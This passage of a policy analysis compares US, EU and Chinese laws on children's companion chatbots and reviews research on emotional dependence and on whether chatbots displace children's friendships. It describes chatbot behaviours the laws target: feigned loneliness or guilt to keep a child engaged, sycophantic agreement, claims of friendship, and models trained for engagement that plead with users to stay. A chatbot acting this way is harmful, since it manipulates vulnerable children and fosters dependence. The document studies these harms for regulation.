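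California deals with both children better. It switches off persistent conversational memory by default, but does not count "information necessary to ensure the child's safety" as part of that memory. The chatbot is therefore allowed to remember the girl's allergy and warn her, and to connect the boy's two messages. An operator could object that a warning based on her allergy is not "necessary" when a general one would do, but a court is unlikely to punish a company for giving the more specific warning. The operator must, however, recognise safety information when the child first mentions it and keep it separate from everything else the child says, which is difficult in practice.

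A parent in California can also switch memory on, whereas New York's clause does not provide for parental consent. California's text is more permissive for 16- and 17-year-olds. An operator may store conversations for a teenager to reopen, provided it does not use them to build a lasting profile. Memory also appears to be allowed on by default at these ages if the operator has effective controls to keep it from weakening the safety measures. Those controls could, for example, prevent the chatbot from returning to subjects that the operator has identified as especially risky, or limit the number of turns in a conversation. Washington's HB 2225 has no rule on memory.

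California's approach seems better. A chatbot that uses its record of a girl's allergy to warn her is hardly exploiting her attachment, and legislators can exempt that use without permitting messages like "I've been thinking about your test all day." Operators might abuse the exception by labeling almost any personal detail as relevant to safety. Requiring them to document what they retain and why would limit this abuse more precisely than making the chatbot forget everything.

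### A shorter list, and the children already attached

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, offers legislators a draft *Model State Law* that addresses simulated attachment by restricting three chatbot features. "Feeling simulation" means that the chatbot presents itself as human or sentient, or as having emotions or desires. "Relationship simulation" means simulating emotional attachment or a personal relationship, including by portraying the chatbot as a friend, romantic partner, therapist or main source of emotional support. "Companionship nudging" means prompting the user to return for support or company.

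The draft would fill some of the gaps in the enacted laws. It covers "You're my best friend", which California's list seems to miss, and "I want you to stay", which expresses a desire even if it expresses no emotion. It has no clause on flattery, so it doesn't raise the question of whether "Great question!" is unlawful, but it also doesn't cover sycophantic agreement that might turn a child against a friend. It doesn't restrict memory as such, but it would limit companies to collecting and storing the minimum information they need for a legitimate purpose. A company could offer minors a version of its chatbot without the three features.

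Public Citizen also warns that children who rely on a chatbot for companionship may be at risk if they lose it overnight, a concern that applies to every law of this kind. It reports that some users have had mental health crises after abrupt updates to chatbots they depended on. It recommends giving companies time to reduce existing users' access gradually, provided they admit no new users during that period.

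If perceived feelings do create obligation and attachment, the children who most need these laws' protection are also the ones a sudden change could hurt most. New York's operators had only nine weeks to prepare, and S9051B does not phase in the change for existing users. A chatbot that told a boy it loved him on 31 December may no longer do so on 1 January, and if he asks what changed, clause (f) limits its use of personal information he shared earlier. Operators would do better to explain the change themselves in December, in a message to the child and, where they can reach one, a parent.

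## Emotional dependence as a legal test

The clauses on secrecy, isolation and simulated feelings mostly concern what a chatbot writes. A rule about emotional dependence can instead concern the effect on the user, in which case it applies even if the messages were gentle. A prosecutor can find "I'd be so lonely without you" in a chat log and compare it with a statute's wording, but the log is much weaker evidence of whether the boy who received the message now needs the chatbot to get to sleep.

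The European Union, China and Colorado all use the concept of emotional dependence, but in different ways. Under the EU's proposed KIDS Act, a chatbot's features would be judged by their likely effect on children. China's rules combine limits on design with duties to respond to the user's condition. Colorado's act mentions emotional dependence but mainly regulates chatbots' outputs.

### Needing a chatbot, liking it and using it often

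A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot if she needs it for emotional stability and finds it hard to stop using it. The signs appear mostly when the chatbot is unavailable or she tries to cut down. A girl who can't calm down after a quarrel until she has told the chatbot about it, and who panics when the app is down for an evening, is probably dependent on it, even if she writes to it for only ten minutes a day.

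Attachment is milder than emotional dependence. An attached child enjoys the chatbot and may miss it on a camping trip, but copes without it. Children also become attached to pets and stuffed toys, usually without harm. Frequent use refers only to time spent. A boy who spends three hours a night reading a chatbot's chemistry explanations may not care about the chatbot at all.

Addiction is a clinical term. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder, in which a person loses control over gaming, puts it before other activities and continues despite the harm, normally for at least a year. It lists no equivalent disorder for chatbot use. A law that required proof of addiction would therefore have no diagnosis to refer to, and would protect many children too late.

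Psychologists have published scales for each of these states, but the main ones come from research on adults. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI measured emotional dependence by adapting the Affective Dependence Scale, which other psychologists had developed for relationships between people. The Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, also from 2025, measures attachment, including how much reassurance a person seeks from an AI. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, from 2024, measures addiction-like signs. None of the three teams validated its scale in minors. Chinese researchers have surveyed several thousand adolescents about dependence on AI in general, but a pupil can rely on AI to write essays without depending on it emotionally.

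A dependence scale written for adults may give misleading results when a child answers it. A 13-year-old might say she "couldn't live without" a chatbot as readily as she would say it of her phone. Her parents may also decide when she goes offline, so a question about failed attempts to cut down would partly measure their rules.

### What the KIDS Act would require

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote for the European Parliament's research service that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. The European Commission proposed one four months later. Under Article 14 of the KIDS Act, providers would have to avoid features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*

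The article would apply to AI companions and to "general conversational chatbots" if minors can access them. The proposal defines the two categories separately, but as Roeingh points out, the boundary matters little. The same duties apply to both, so a company would gain nothing by calling its companion a general assistant.

Under this wording, a feature must simulate a relationship and do so in a way likely to create dependence. A chatbot that calls itself a girl's friend meets the first requirement but not necessarily the second. A reward for logging in daily might make a child's use compulsive without simulating any relationship, so this article might not cover it. A chatbot that never calls itself a friend but is always sympathetic and always agrees is a harder case. Roeingh notes that such behaviour can arise from how developers train a language model, and that Article 14 does not expressly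 address training. The reference to "system behaviors" may still be wide enough to cover the result of that training.

The proposal also contains rules that do not depend on anyone proving dependence:

- By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- A social network, video platform or game could not switch on an embedded chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.
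- Minors would have to be able to opt out of it easily.

An inspector could check each of these in an afternoon, but the rule on dependence would require much more evidence. Providers would have to assess risks before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards, so a company would need some basis for predicting how children would respond over months. It could compare a version of its chatbot that says it missed the user with one that doesn't, and test whether children who use the first find it harder to go without. It would have to repeat this for different ages, since a design that doesn't affect a 17-year-old may strongly affect a 10-year-old.

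A court could read the word "likely" to mean that an ordinary child would probably become dependent on a feature, or that the feature would predictably make some children dependent. If a million children use a feature and 5% of them, or 50,000, become dependent on it, the feature is lawful under the first reading but probably not under the second. EU law on unfair commercial practices judges a practice aimed at a vulnerable group by its effect on the average member of that group. This would help if the group were defined as "children", but less if the harm fell on a lonely minority of them.

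The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can each still amend the Commission's text.

### What the AI Act already prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort a person's behaviour. The technique must impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate prohibition covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or reasonably likely significant harm, but it does not require a manipulative technique.

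The bans in Article 5 of the AI Act would cover some extreme cases of emotional dependence. If a company's chatbot worked out that a 12-year-old was afraid of being abandoned, and threatened to leave her unless she stayed up all night, the company would have trouble defending this. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on Article 5 also give the example of a game that uses AI to personalise unpredictable rewards for children and so encourages compulsive play.

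The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability are poorly suited to attachment that forms gradually. A chatbot that comforts a boy every evening may not use any technique that a court would call purposefully manipulative. The ban on exploiting vulnerability does not require such a technique, but a regulator would still have to identify the behaviour that the chatbot had distorted and show that the harm was significant. These conditions might be met if the boy felt unable to sleep without the chatbot, but not if he only preferred it to a diary. The regulator would not have to prove that the company intended harm, since an effect on behaviour can be enough.

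For many chatbots, the AI Act's other main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*. The European consumer federation BEUC, in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), calls the act's safeguards on manipulation and dependency "feeble". That is a fair description where companionship is concerned, though legislators did not write Article 5 with companion chatbots in mind. The KIDS Act would lower the threshold to likely dependence, without also requiring proof of a distorted decision or significant harm.

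### China's rules on human-like services

China acted before Europe. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft measures on 27 December 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* Consultation closed on 25 January 2026, and the regulator and four other authorities adopted the final measures on 10 April, as Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic Interactive Artificial Intelligence Services* records. Chinese companies have had to comply with rules on dependence since the measures took effect on 15 July.

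The draft covered AI products that communicate and think in human-like ways and "engage in emotional interaction with humans". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that regulators could apply this definition to companions alone or to virtually all chatbots. China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026) describes the final measures as covering "continuous emotional interactions". If regulators take the word "continuous" seriously, the measures should not cover a homework assistant that sympathises just once about a bad mark.

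The December draft addressed displacement more directly than any of the American clauses. It told providers not to make it a design goal to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or induce addiction and dependence. Its weakness is the word "goal", which leaves room for the same argument about intent as Washington's "designed to".

The draft also required providers to be able to assess users' emotions and their degree of dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. After two hours of continuous use, the service had to prompt the user to take a break. For minors, the draft required a special mode and a guardian's explicit consent to emotional companionship. Providers had to let guardians receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and set time limits.

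The final measures also impose requirements on emotional dependency, the protection of minors and addiction prevention, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Article 10 contains their design requirement, according to Digital Policy Alert. China Daily reports that services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour, trigger extreme emotional responses or promote harmful habits. The prohibition on triggering extreme emotional responses depends on the child's reaction. The same sad story might leave one child unmoved and another in distress, so an operator cannot tell from the words alone whether it is prohibited.

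A duty to assess dependence reduces children's privacy. To notice that a child is becoming dependent, a company must analyse how the child feels and how their use changes, which means keeping a record of some of their most private conversations or of conclusions drawn from them. This conflicts with the KIDS Act's limit on memory. The Act's safety exception might let a provider keep enough to detect dependence, but a company could then use the exception to justify keeping nearly everything. A provider could reduce the conflict by recording only patterns of use, such as a child repeatedly returning within minutes of logging off, and not what the child wrote. However, these records would miss a child who depends on the chatbot but uses it for only ten minutes a day.

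### Colorado's simulated dependence

The law Colorado enacted, as Tobey and colleagues quote it, requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "formulating, structuring, or optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence". The verb "simulates" makes little sense with isolation but more with emotional dependence, since a chatbot that writes "I need you, please don't leave me" is simulating its own dependence on the child.

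On that reading, the clause has little to do with whether the child depends on the chatbot. A boy might, for example, be unable to get through a school day without a chatbot that has never claimed to need him. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's fiscal note describes the duty more broadly, as preventing the generation or communication of emotional dependence "between an AI service and minors", which could cover the child's dependence on the chatbot as well as the reverse. But the note is a summary, and a court would start with the verb in the statute.

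The words "formulating, structuring, or optimizing" refer to how a system produces a response. If a developer tunes a model for longer conversations and it learns to plead with users to stay, a prosecutor could argue that the operator failed to prevent the optimizing of such responses. Colorado's text may therefore apply to training more directly than Article 14 of the KIDS Act does, although it still requires operators to prevent a kind of response.

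The August draft of the attorney general's rules does not define emotional dependence. Besides the items on withdrawal from adults and on presenting the chatbot as the child's preferred relationship, the Colorado Department of Law's list of behaviours to test for includes:

- suggesting that the user is talking to a human;
- claiming to be in a romantic relationship between a minor and an adult;
- encouraging the minor to keep conversations secret;
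- expressing loneliness, abandonment, guilt or distress to keep the minor engaged.

These are all things a chatbot might write. The draft comes closer to describing the user's state in its guidance on which school tools and software features are exempt. Under that guidance, the department would look for features that increase emotional intensity from one session to the next, or that create "reinforcement loops" bringing users back for reassurance. Such a loop could plausibly lead to dependence, and an operator could look for it in usage records. But the draft omits this description from the list of behaviours to test for in covered chatbots.

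The draft would also turn memory off by default for minors, the same rule as in the KIDS Act and Adam's Law, with a similar exception for data kept for a child's safety.

The rules were still not final in late October. Business groups asked that month for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy organisations asked for stronger rules. The act does not require the attorney general to make rules about chatbots, so its duties begin on 1 January 2027 whether or not dependence has been defined by then. Tobey and colleagues expect Colorado's final rules to influence regulators and courts elsewhere, because no other state with a companion-chatbot law had published comparable guidance by September.

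### Two hours every night

A 15-year-old girl talks to a companion chatbot for two hours every night. She says it makes her feel better, and she sees her friends as much as before.

Under the KIDS Act, the girl's case would be one weak piece of evidence about a product. Two hours a night is frequent use, and feeling better may only mean that she had a pleasant evening. A regulator would ask how the chatbot's relationship features are likely to affect children in general. If many other children became distressed when they tried to stop, the provider might have to remove a feature that has not harmed her. If nearly all children were like her, the feature would probably be lawful, even if the chatbot called itself her best friend.

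China's December draft would require the provider to consider whether she was dependent, but nothing in her account would require it to intervene. Her two hours of use would not trigger the draft's reminder, which applied only to continuous use of more than two hours. She would still need her guardian's consent, because the draft required it for any minor using a chatbot for emotional companionship, whether or not the minor showed signs of harm.

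In Colorado, a child's mood and friendships would not affect whether the clause on emotional dependence applies. A chatbot that tells her each night that it will be miserable until she returns is producing the kind of response that the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent. If the chatbot only listens and sympathises, the clause probably does not apply.

Now suppose that by spring she still sees her friends, but cries when the app is down and has twice deleted it and reinstalled it the same night. The chatbot's messages have not changed, so Colorado's clause still does not apply. The Chinese draft would require intervention if the provider recognised her condition as addiction, and under the KIDS Act her case would now count against the design. She would meet the definition of emotional dependence though she has lost no friends, so a law concerned only with displacement would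 not cover her either.

In autumn, nobody could have told which way she was heading. Relief from a bad mood is a benefit, but it could also teach her to reach for the chatbot whenever she feels low. The clearest way to tell benefit from dependence would be to take the chatbot away for a week and see how she copes. A company could hardly do that to a child it suspected was dependent, but it could learn something from accidental outages, or by asking her how she felt after a holiday without the chatbot.

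### Proving a likely harm before it happens

An outcome test can reach harm that no single sentence reveals. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child, promises always to be there and invites the child back whenever someone misunderstands them. A list of forbidden phrases would catch some of these messages but miss the pattern, and a company could train its chatbot to avoid the listed phrases while keeping the effect. If the legal test is dependence itself, a company cannot pass by changing the chatbot's wording while its young users still cannot stop using it.

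The test is much harder to apply before release, when no child has yet used the product for months. A two-week trial might show which version children like more, but probably not which one they will later be unable to give up. A longer trial would have to deliberately expose some children to a design the company suspects of causing dependence, and an ethics board might well refuse to approve it. The company might also have replaced the model by the time the results arrived.

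Using data from existing products avoids the delay but leaves the cause of dependence uncertain. If heavy users of a companion chatbot are more dependent than light users, the chatbot may have made them so, or unhappy children may have sought it out because they had nobody else. A company accused of causing dependence will point to the second explanation, which will be correct for some of its users. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers need to randomly assign children to different versions of the chatbot or follow the same children over time, preferably both.

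This is a serious objection to punishing a company merely because some of its users became dependent, but a weaker one to requiring it to assess the risk. "Likely" does not mean certain, so a regulator can act on partial evidence, such as experiments with adults, complaints from parents and what happened with similar products. If regulators had to wait for full evidence, a company could protect itself by never studying its product's effect on children. Pre-release testing has its own problems, but Colorado's list would be useful because an operator can test for those outputs before release, while any effect on the child appears only later.

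Monitoring after release is therefore the part of the European proposal that matters most for dependence, but Roeingh reports that micro and small enterprises would be exempt from it. The EU generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. A companion app built on another company's model could stay within those limits and still have many young users. An exemption based on the number of minors who use the service would spare small companies that pose little risk, while still requiring the makers of popular companion apps to monitor how their products affect minors.

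## Whether chatbots displace children's human relationships

The clauses on isolation, reliance and simulated feelings share a factual premise: a chatbot can take the place of people in a child's life. That premise combines four claims:

- Lonely children use chatbots more than other children do.
- Using a chatbot reduces children's contact with people.
- Particular chatbot behaviours, such as feigned loneliness, cause the reduction.
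- Chatbots affect children more than adults.

Large surveys of pupils support the claim about lonely children. Some studies of adults link heavy chatbot use to less human contact, but almost nobody has tested this in children. Few experiments have measured the separate effects of the chatbot behaviours that the laws restrict. The belief that children are more vulnerable than adults is based mainly on what psychologists know about adolescence in general.

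### Displacement, compensation and stimulation

Displacement occurs when chatbot use reduces the amount or quality of a person's human contact. In the simplest case, the chatbot takes up time, as when a girl talks to it after school instead of ringing her cousin as she used to. Or she might still ring her cousin but say less, because she has already told the chatbot about her day.

In compensation, a child already lacks contact with people before turning to a chatbot. For example, a boy who knows nobody at his new school might talk to a chatbot in the evenings, when he would otherwise be alone. In stimulation, chatbot use leads to more contact with people, as when a shy girl uses a chatbot to rehearse asking a classmate to lunch and then asks the next day.

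A child can go through more than one of these. The boy at the new school may start out compensating, then find the chatbot so comfortable that by spring he has stopped trying to make friends.

| | What comes first | Contact with people over time | What a randomised trial would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Chatbot use | Falls after use rises | Chatbot users see people less than a control group does |
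| Compensation | Lack of contact | Is low already and stays low | No difference in contact, though chatbot users may feel better |
| Stimulation | Chatbot use | Rises after use rises | Chatbot users see people more than a control group does |

A survey taken on a single day cannot distinguish displacement, compensation and stimulation. Displacement and compensation both predict that heavy users will be lonelier than other children. Stimulation predicts this too for a while, since a shy girl may be surveyed before she makes a friend. As with dependence, researchers can separate the three only by following the same children over time or by assigning the chatbot at random.

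Studies also need to measure children's contact with other people. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes loneliness as a perceived gap between the connection people want and the connection they have. A child could therefore see fewer people without feeling lonelier, if the chatbot fills the gap. Most of the research measures loneliness or well-being, so displacement has to be inferred. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* instead studies displacement that users themselves attribute to the chatbot. But it is easier for a student to count the evenings she spent on an app than to say how she would have spent them otherwise.

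### Lonelier children turn to chatbots more

In the largest study of children, Kamilla Bonnesen and colleagues surveyed 39,761 Ontario pupils in grades 4 to 12 between May 2025 and March 2026. About 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*. These pupils were lonelier and felt that they mattered less to other people. Serious emotional problems, as the researchers defined them, affected 57.7% of the pupils who used AI in this way and 29.2% of the others. After adjustment for loneliness, demographics and use of AI for schoolwork, such problems were still 26% more common among the pupils who sought support. Bonnesen said this did not mean that AI was causing their struggles.

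Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), an American survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found a similar pattern in March 2026. Of the children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. This is weak evidence about companionship, because the survey counted search summaries and image generators as AI. The questions about what children used AI for are more useful. Among AI users who found it hard to make friends, 48% had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who did not find it hard at all.

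In Denmark, Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt surveyed 1,599 high-school students and read their descriptions of what they discussed with chatbots. *Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that only 39 students, or 2.4%, had held social or emotionally supportive conversations with chatbots in the past month. These students were lonelier than both those who used chatbots for practical purposes and those who did not use them, and they tended to start these conversations when they felt lonely or low. This pattern is consistent with students using chatbots to compensate for a lack of human connection, but 39 students are too few to show much about which kinds of children do this.

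In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of people with AI partners, young adults describe using chatbots to compensate for a lack of human connection. One participant had no family or friends nearby, struggled to connect with peers because of their ethnicity, and so turned to Character.AI.

The only evidence in minors on whether poor mental health or dependence on AI comes first is from a study that followed Chinese adolescents, reviewed in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026). Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The adolescents' wish to escape their feelings and find social connection helped explain the link, which favours compensation. But the study measured dependence on AI in general, which can include schoolwork, and its outcomes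 were anxiety and depression, so it cannot show whether the adolescents saw less of their friends.

The evidence is therefore fairly strong that lonely and troubled children use chatbots more for emotional support. This does not show that chatbots displace children's human relationships, and the Chinese result suggests that much of the link would exist even if chatbots displaced none of those relationships.

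### Whether chatbot use reduces contact with people

Most children probably spend too little time with chatbots to lose much time with friends. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, found that the median young user of generative AI apps spent 0.18 minutes (about 11 seconds) a day on them. The mean was 2.4 minutes, and the heaviest users spent more than 40. App figures can miss chatbots opened in a laptop's browser, and use may have grown since. Still, if displacement works by taking up time, it can affect only a small minority of children. Chatbots could also replace the people children confide in without taking up much time, because a girl needs only five minutes to tell a chatbot what she would otherwise have told her sister.

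Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, and its head of research, Michael Robb, interpreted its 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers differently. Steyer spoke of a generation that was replacing human connection, in the press release *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). Robb said that teenagers "still spend more time with real friends", according to Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025). Futurism reported that 31% of the teenagers surveyed found conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with friends. That may be a warning sign, but a teenager can enjoy both. The questionnaire, reproduced in Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), also counted role-play with characters from shows, games or books as companion use, so some of the satisfying conversations may have been closer to a game than to a friendship.

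#### Following adults for a year

The most direct evidence for displacement comes from adults who use Character.AI. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how much chatbots were part of users' daily lives, how much users turned to them for companionship and how much users disclosed to them. On all three measures, people who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person. A user whose involvement was one standard deviation above average spent roughly a sixth of a standard deviation less time with people (standardised coefficients from −0.14 to −0.17). Those who spent less time with people also reported lower well-being.

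This association is modest, and the study cannot show that anyone's in-person contact fell, because it measured that contact only at the second survey. The heavy users may have seen just as few people a year earlier, which would mean they were using chatbots to compensate for a lack of contact. The equation for in-person time adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used chatbots, but not for how isolated they were at the start.

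About 63% of the original participants also dropped out, mostly because they had left the platform where the researchers recruited them. Heavier users were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they acknowledge that the adjustment can't account for differences they didn't observe. A quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots by then, so even people who seek out companion chatbots often stop using them.

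In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, which made it easier to see whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. Increased chatbot use predicted greater emotional isolation, which they measured with a single question. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that this effect appeared four months later. Chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt more emotionally isolated or less socially connected went on to use chatbots more, apparently to compensate. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

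A Finnish team compared the Reddit posts of people who took up Replika with those of similar people who did not, using statistical techniques to isolate the chatbot's effect. The Replika users' posts came to contain more signals of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. But many of the 18 users the team interviewed had turned to a companion during grief or after a break-up, and a comparison based on earlier posts could easily miss such events.

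#### Randomised trials

Random assignment deals with this problem because chance decides who gets the chatbot. The largest trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), was run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI and had 981 participants over four weeks. The researchers assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one, and to have open-ended, impersonal or personal conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse on these measures.

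That last result is the only one in the trial that did not come from random assignment, so it does not prove harm, though newspapers and legislators could easily take it as proof. A participant who was having a lonely month may have talked to the chatbot more because of the loneliness. And because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the trial cannot show what would have happened without one.

A smaller trial did include people without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers had some of the 183 participants chat with Replika for three weeks and others play word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.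 This is the cleanest test of displacement so far, but 183 people are too few to detect a small effect, three weeks is a short time for a friendship to weaken, and people asked to use Replika may respond differently from those who seek it out.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only texting a person reduced loneliness. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a reduction of about 9%, compared with about 2% for both the chatbot and the journal.

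The Canadian trial doesn't show that chatbots take people away from their friends, and the researchers say it doesn't show any harm. But it does show what students would lose if chatbots displaced their friends. A student who spends 15 minutes a day with a chatbot instead of texting a classmate misses the benefit of texting, because the chatbot helps no more than a diary.

It is plausible that chatbots displace children's human relationships, but there is little direct evidence for or against this. The adult studies give some reason to worry about heavy users over a year, but little for any user over a few weeks.

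### Which chatbot behaviours matter

Most of the new laws restrict what a chatbot may write or remember, so their effect on children's friendships depends on whether those behaviours displace those friendships. To find out, researchers would have to change the behaviours and keep everything else the same.

The MIT and OpenAI trial came closest to testing whether a chatbot's behavior displaces human relationships. Changing how the chatbot behaved did not change how participants fared, which is some evidence that a warmer style does not do damage by itself, at least within four weeks. The trial did not vary whether the chatbot belittled participants' friends or feigned hurt when participants left. The Harvard experiments on goodbyes did vary whether the chatbot gave clinging replies, but they measured how long adults kept talking, not whether they saw fewer people afterwards.

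In the Replika trial, participants who wanted company came to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with people. Those effects were not necessarily harmful. This pattern among the chatbot's users did not result from random assignment, so it does not show that making a chatbot less human-like would change anything.

*I am here for you* (2025), an experiment with adolescents, compared a chatbot that talks like a best friend with one that is open about being a machine. It reports that the best-friend style appeals especially to adolescents who are socially and emotionally vulnerable. If that style does harm friendships, it will tend to reach the children who have the fewest friends. But a child's preference for a warm chatbot doesn't show whether she has less contact with friends and family.

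A chatbot might displace a child's relationships without sending any objectionable message. In the Canadian trial, students were more likely to respond in kind to a person than to the chatbot. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests in the UBC Psychology report that giving support, as well as receiving it, makes people feel that they matter. A chatbot that fully complied with New York's law would still have no need for a child's support. Because comforting a chatbot helps nobody, the law is right to forbid chatbots from pretending to need it.

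Zhang and colleagues argue that risks can build up over many conversations even if each one is harmless. If they are right, limiting how long children use a chatbot and how much it remembers would protect their friendships better than forbidding specific sentences, though no trial has compared the two approaches.

A trial that removes a suspected harm would be easier to run ethically than one that exposes children to it. A company could remove guilt-inducing replies for a random half of its existing users and, after three months, ask both groups how often they had seen or confided in other people. Companies routinely compare versions of their products this way, though usually to see which one people use more.

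### Applying results from adults to children

Apart from the surveys and the Chinese study, nearly all of this evidence concerns adults. The average participant in the Character.AI study was 30 at the first survey.

There are developmental reasons to expect stronger effects in children than in adults. In ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), a researcher named Ha argues that teenagers learn how relationships work through emotionally charged interactions with friends, romantic partners and family, and that these experiences are building blocks for later life. If so, a 14-year-old who spends a year with a chatbot may miss learning how to make up after a quarrel, in addition to losing the company that an adult would also lose. Nagata and colleagues add that adolescents are unusually sensitive to their peers and that the parts of the brain involved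 in self-control are still maturing.

These are reasons to expect a larger effect, but nobody has measured one. There are also reasons to expect a smaller one. Most children have to spend the day in a classroom and many eat dinner with their families, so they cannot withdraw as completely as an adult who lives alone. A teenager might spend almost as many hours with other people as before, even if she stopped telling any of them what was on her mind. A study that copied the adult question about time spent with people would miss this change. Asking children whom they last told about a problem would probably reveal more.

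The Canadian students were the closest in age to teenagers, but they had just started university, where students have many opportunities for social interaction, as senior author Elizabeth Dunn said. A 14-year-old who is bullied by classmates or stuck at home with an illness has few such opportunities. She may have nobody to talk to except the chatbot, and in that case texting a friendly stranger is the wrong comparison.

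To test whether children are more vulnerable than adults, researchers would have to give both groups the same chatbot and ask them the same questions, which none of these studies did. Until one does, researchers can use adult results to decide which harms to look for in children, but not to estimate how common or how large those harms are.

### Relief, rehearsal and somebody to tell

The evidence of benefit has much the same limits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues asked adults how lonely they felt before and after talking to a chatbot each day for a week. Loneliness fell by about 7.6 points after a conversation, from an average of 36.6, which was more relief than participants had expected. But loneliness also fell over the week in a control group that had no chatbot. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring in themselves.

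This fits the Canadian trial, where the chatbot seemed to ease bad moods but did no more for loneliness over two weeks than keeping a journal. A chatbot may well help someone feel better on a lonely evening without reducing their loneliness over a month.

Findings differ on who benefits from AI companions. Among Japanese adults, the link between AI companions and higher well-being was strongest for the loneliest people, according to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) raises the opposite concern in its title.

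Feeling supported by chatbots may both reduce and increase loneliness in the same people. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, Hu (2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely, but they also became more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The study did not assign chatbots at random, so other differences between the students could explain both findings.

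In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 40% of children who used AI had practised conversations or social skills with it. The share was 47% among those who found it hard to make friends. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that users of companion chatbots also often describe such practice as a benefit. If the practice helps children form relationships, a rule that made chatbots avoid personal subjects would take that help away from the children who need it most. But nobody seems to have checked whether children who rehearse with a chatbot go on to talk to more people. A chatbot may also be a poor stand-in for a classmate, because practising invitations with one that always says yes doesn't prepare a child for an indifferent reply. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) lists unrealistic expectations of relationships, caused by agreeable answers, among the possible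 risks.

The best evidence about children with nobody to confide in comes from England. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* found that 662 of 24,132 pupils (2.7%) had used AI for mental health support in the past year. Of those who rated it, 56% found it helpful and 13% unhelpful. About 92% of the 662 had also received support elsewhere, and nearly half had used formal services. Most of these pupils therefore used the chatbot in addition to human help, which is evidence against exclusive reliance but does not show whether they confided in people less than before.

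The remaining 52 pupils reported no other support. They are a tiny share of the sample, but they would lose the most if a restriction cut off the chatbot. Pupils who were transgender or gender-diverse, and those who often went without enough food, had roughly twice the odds of using AI for support, so a restriction would be more likely to take support away from them.

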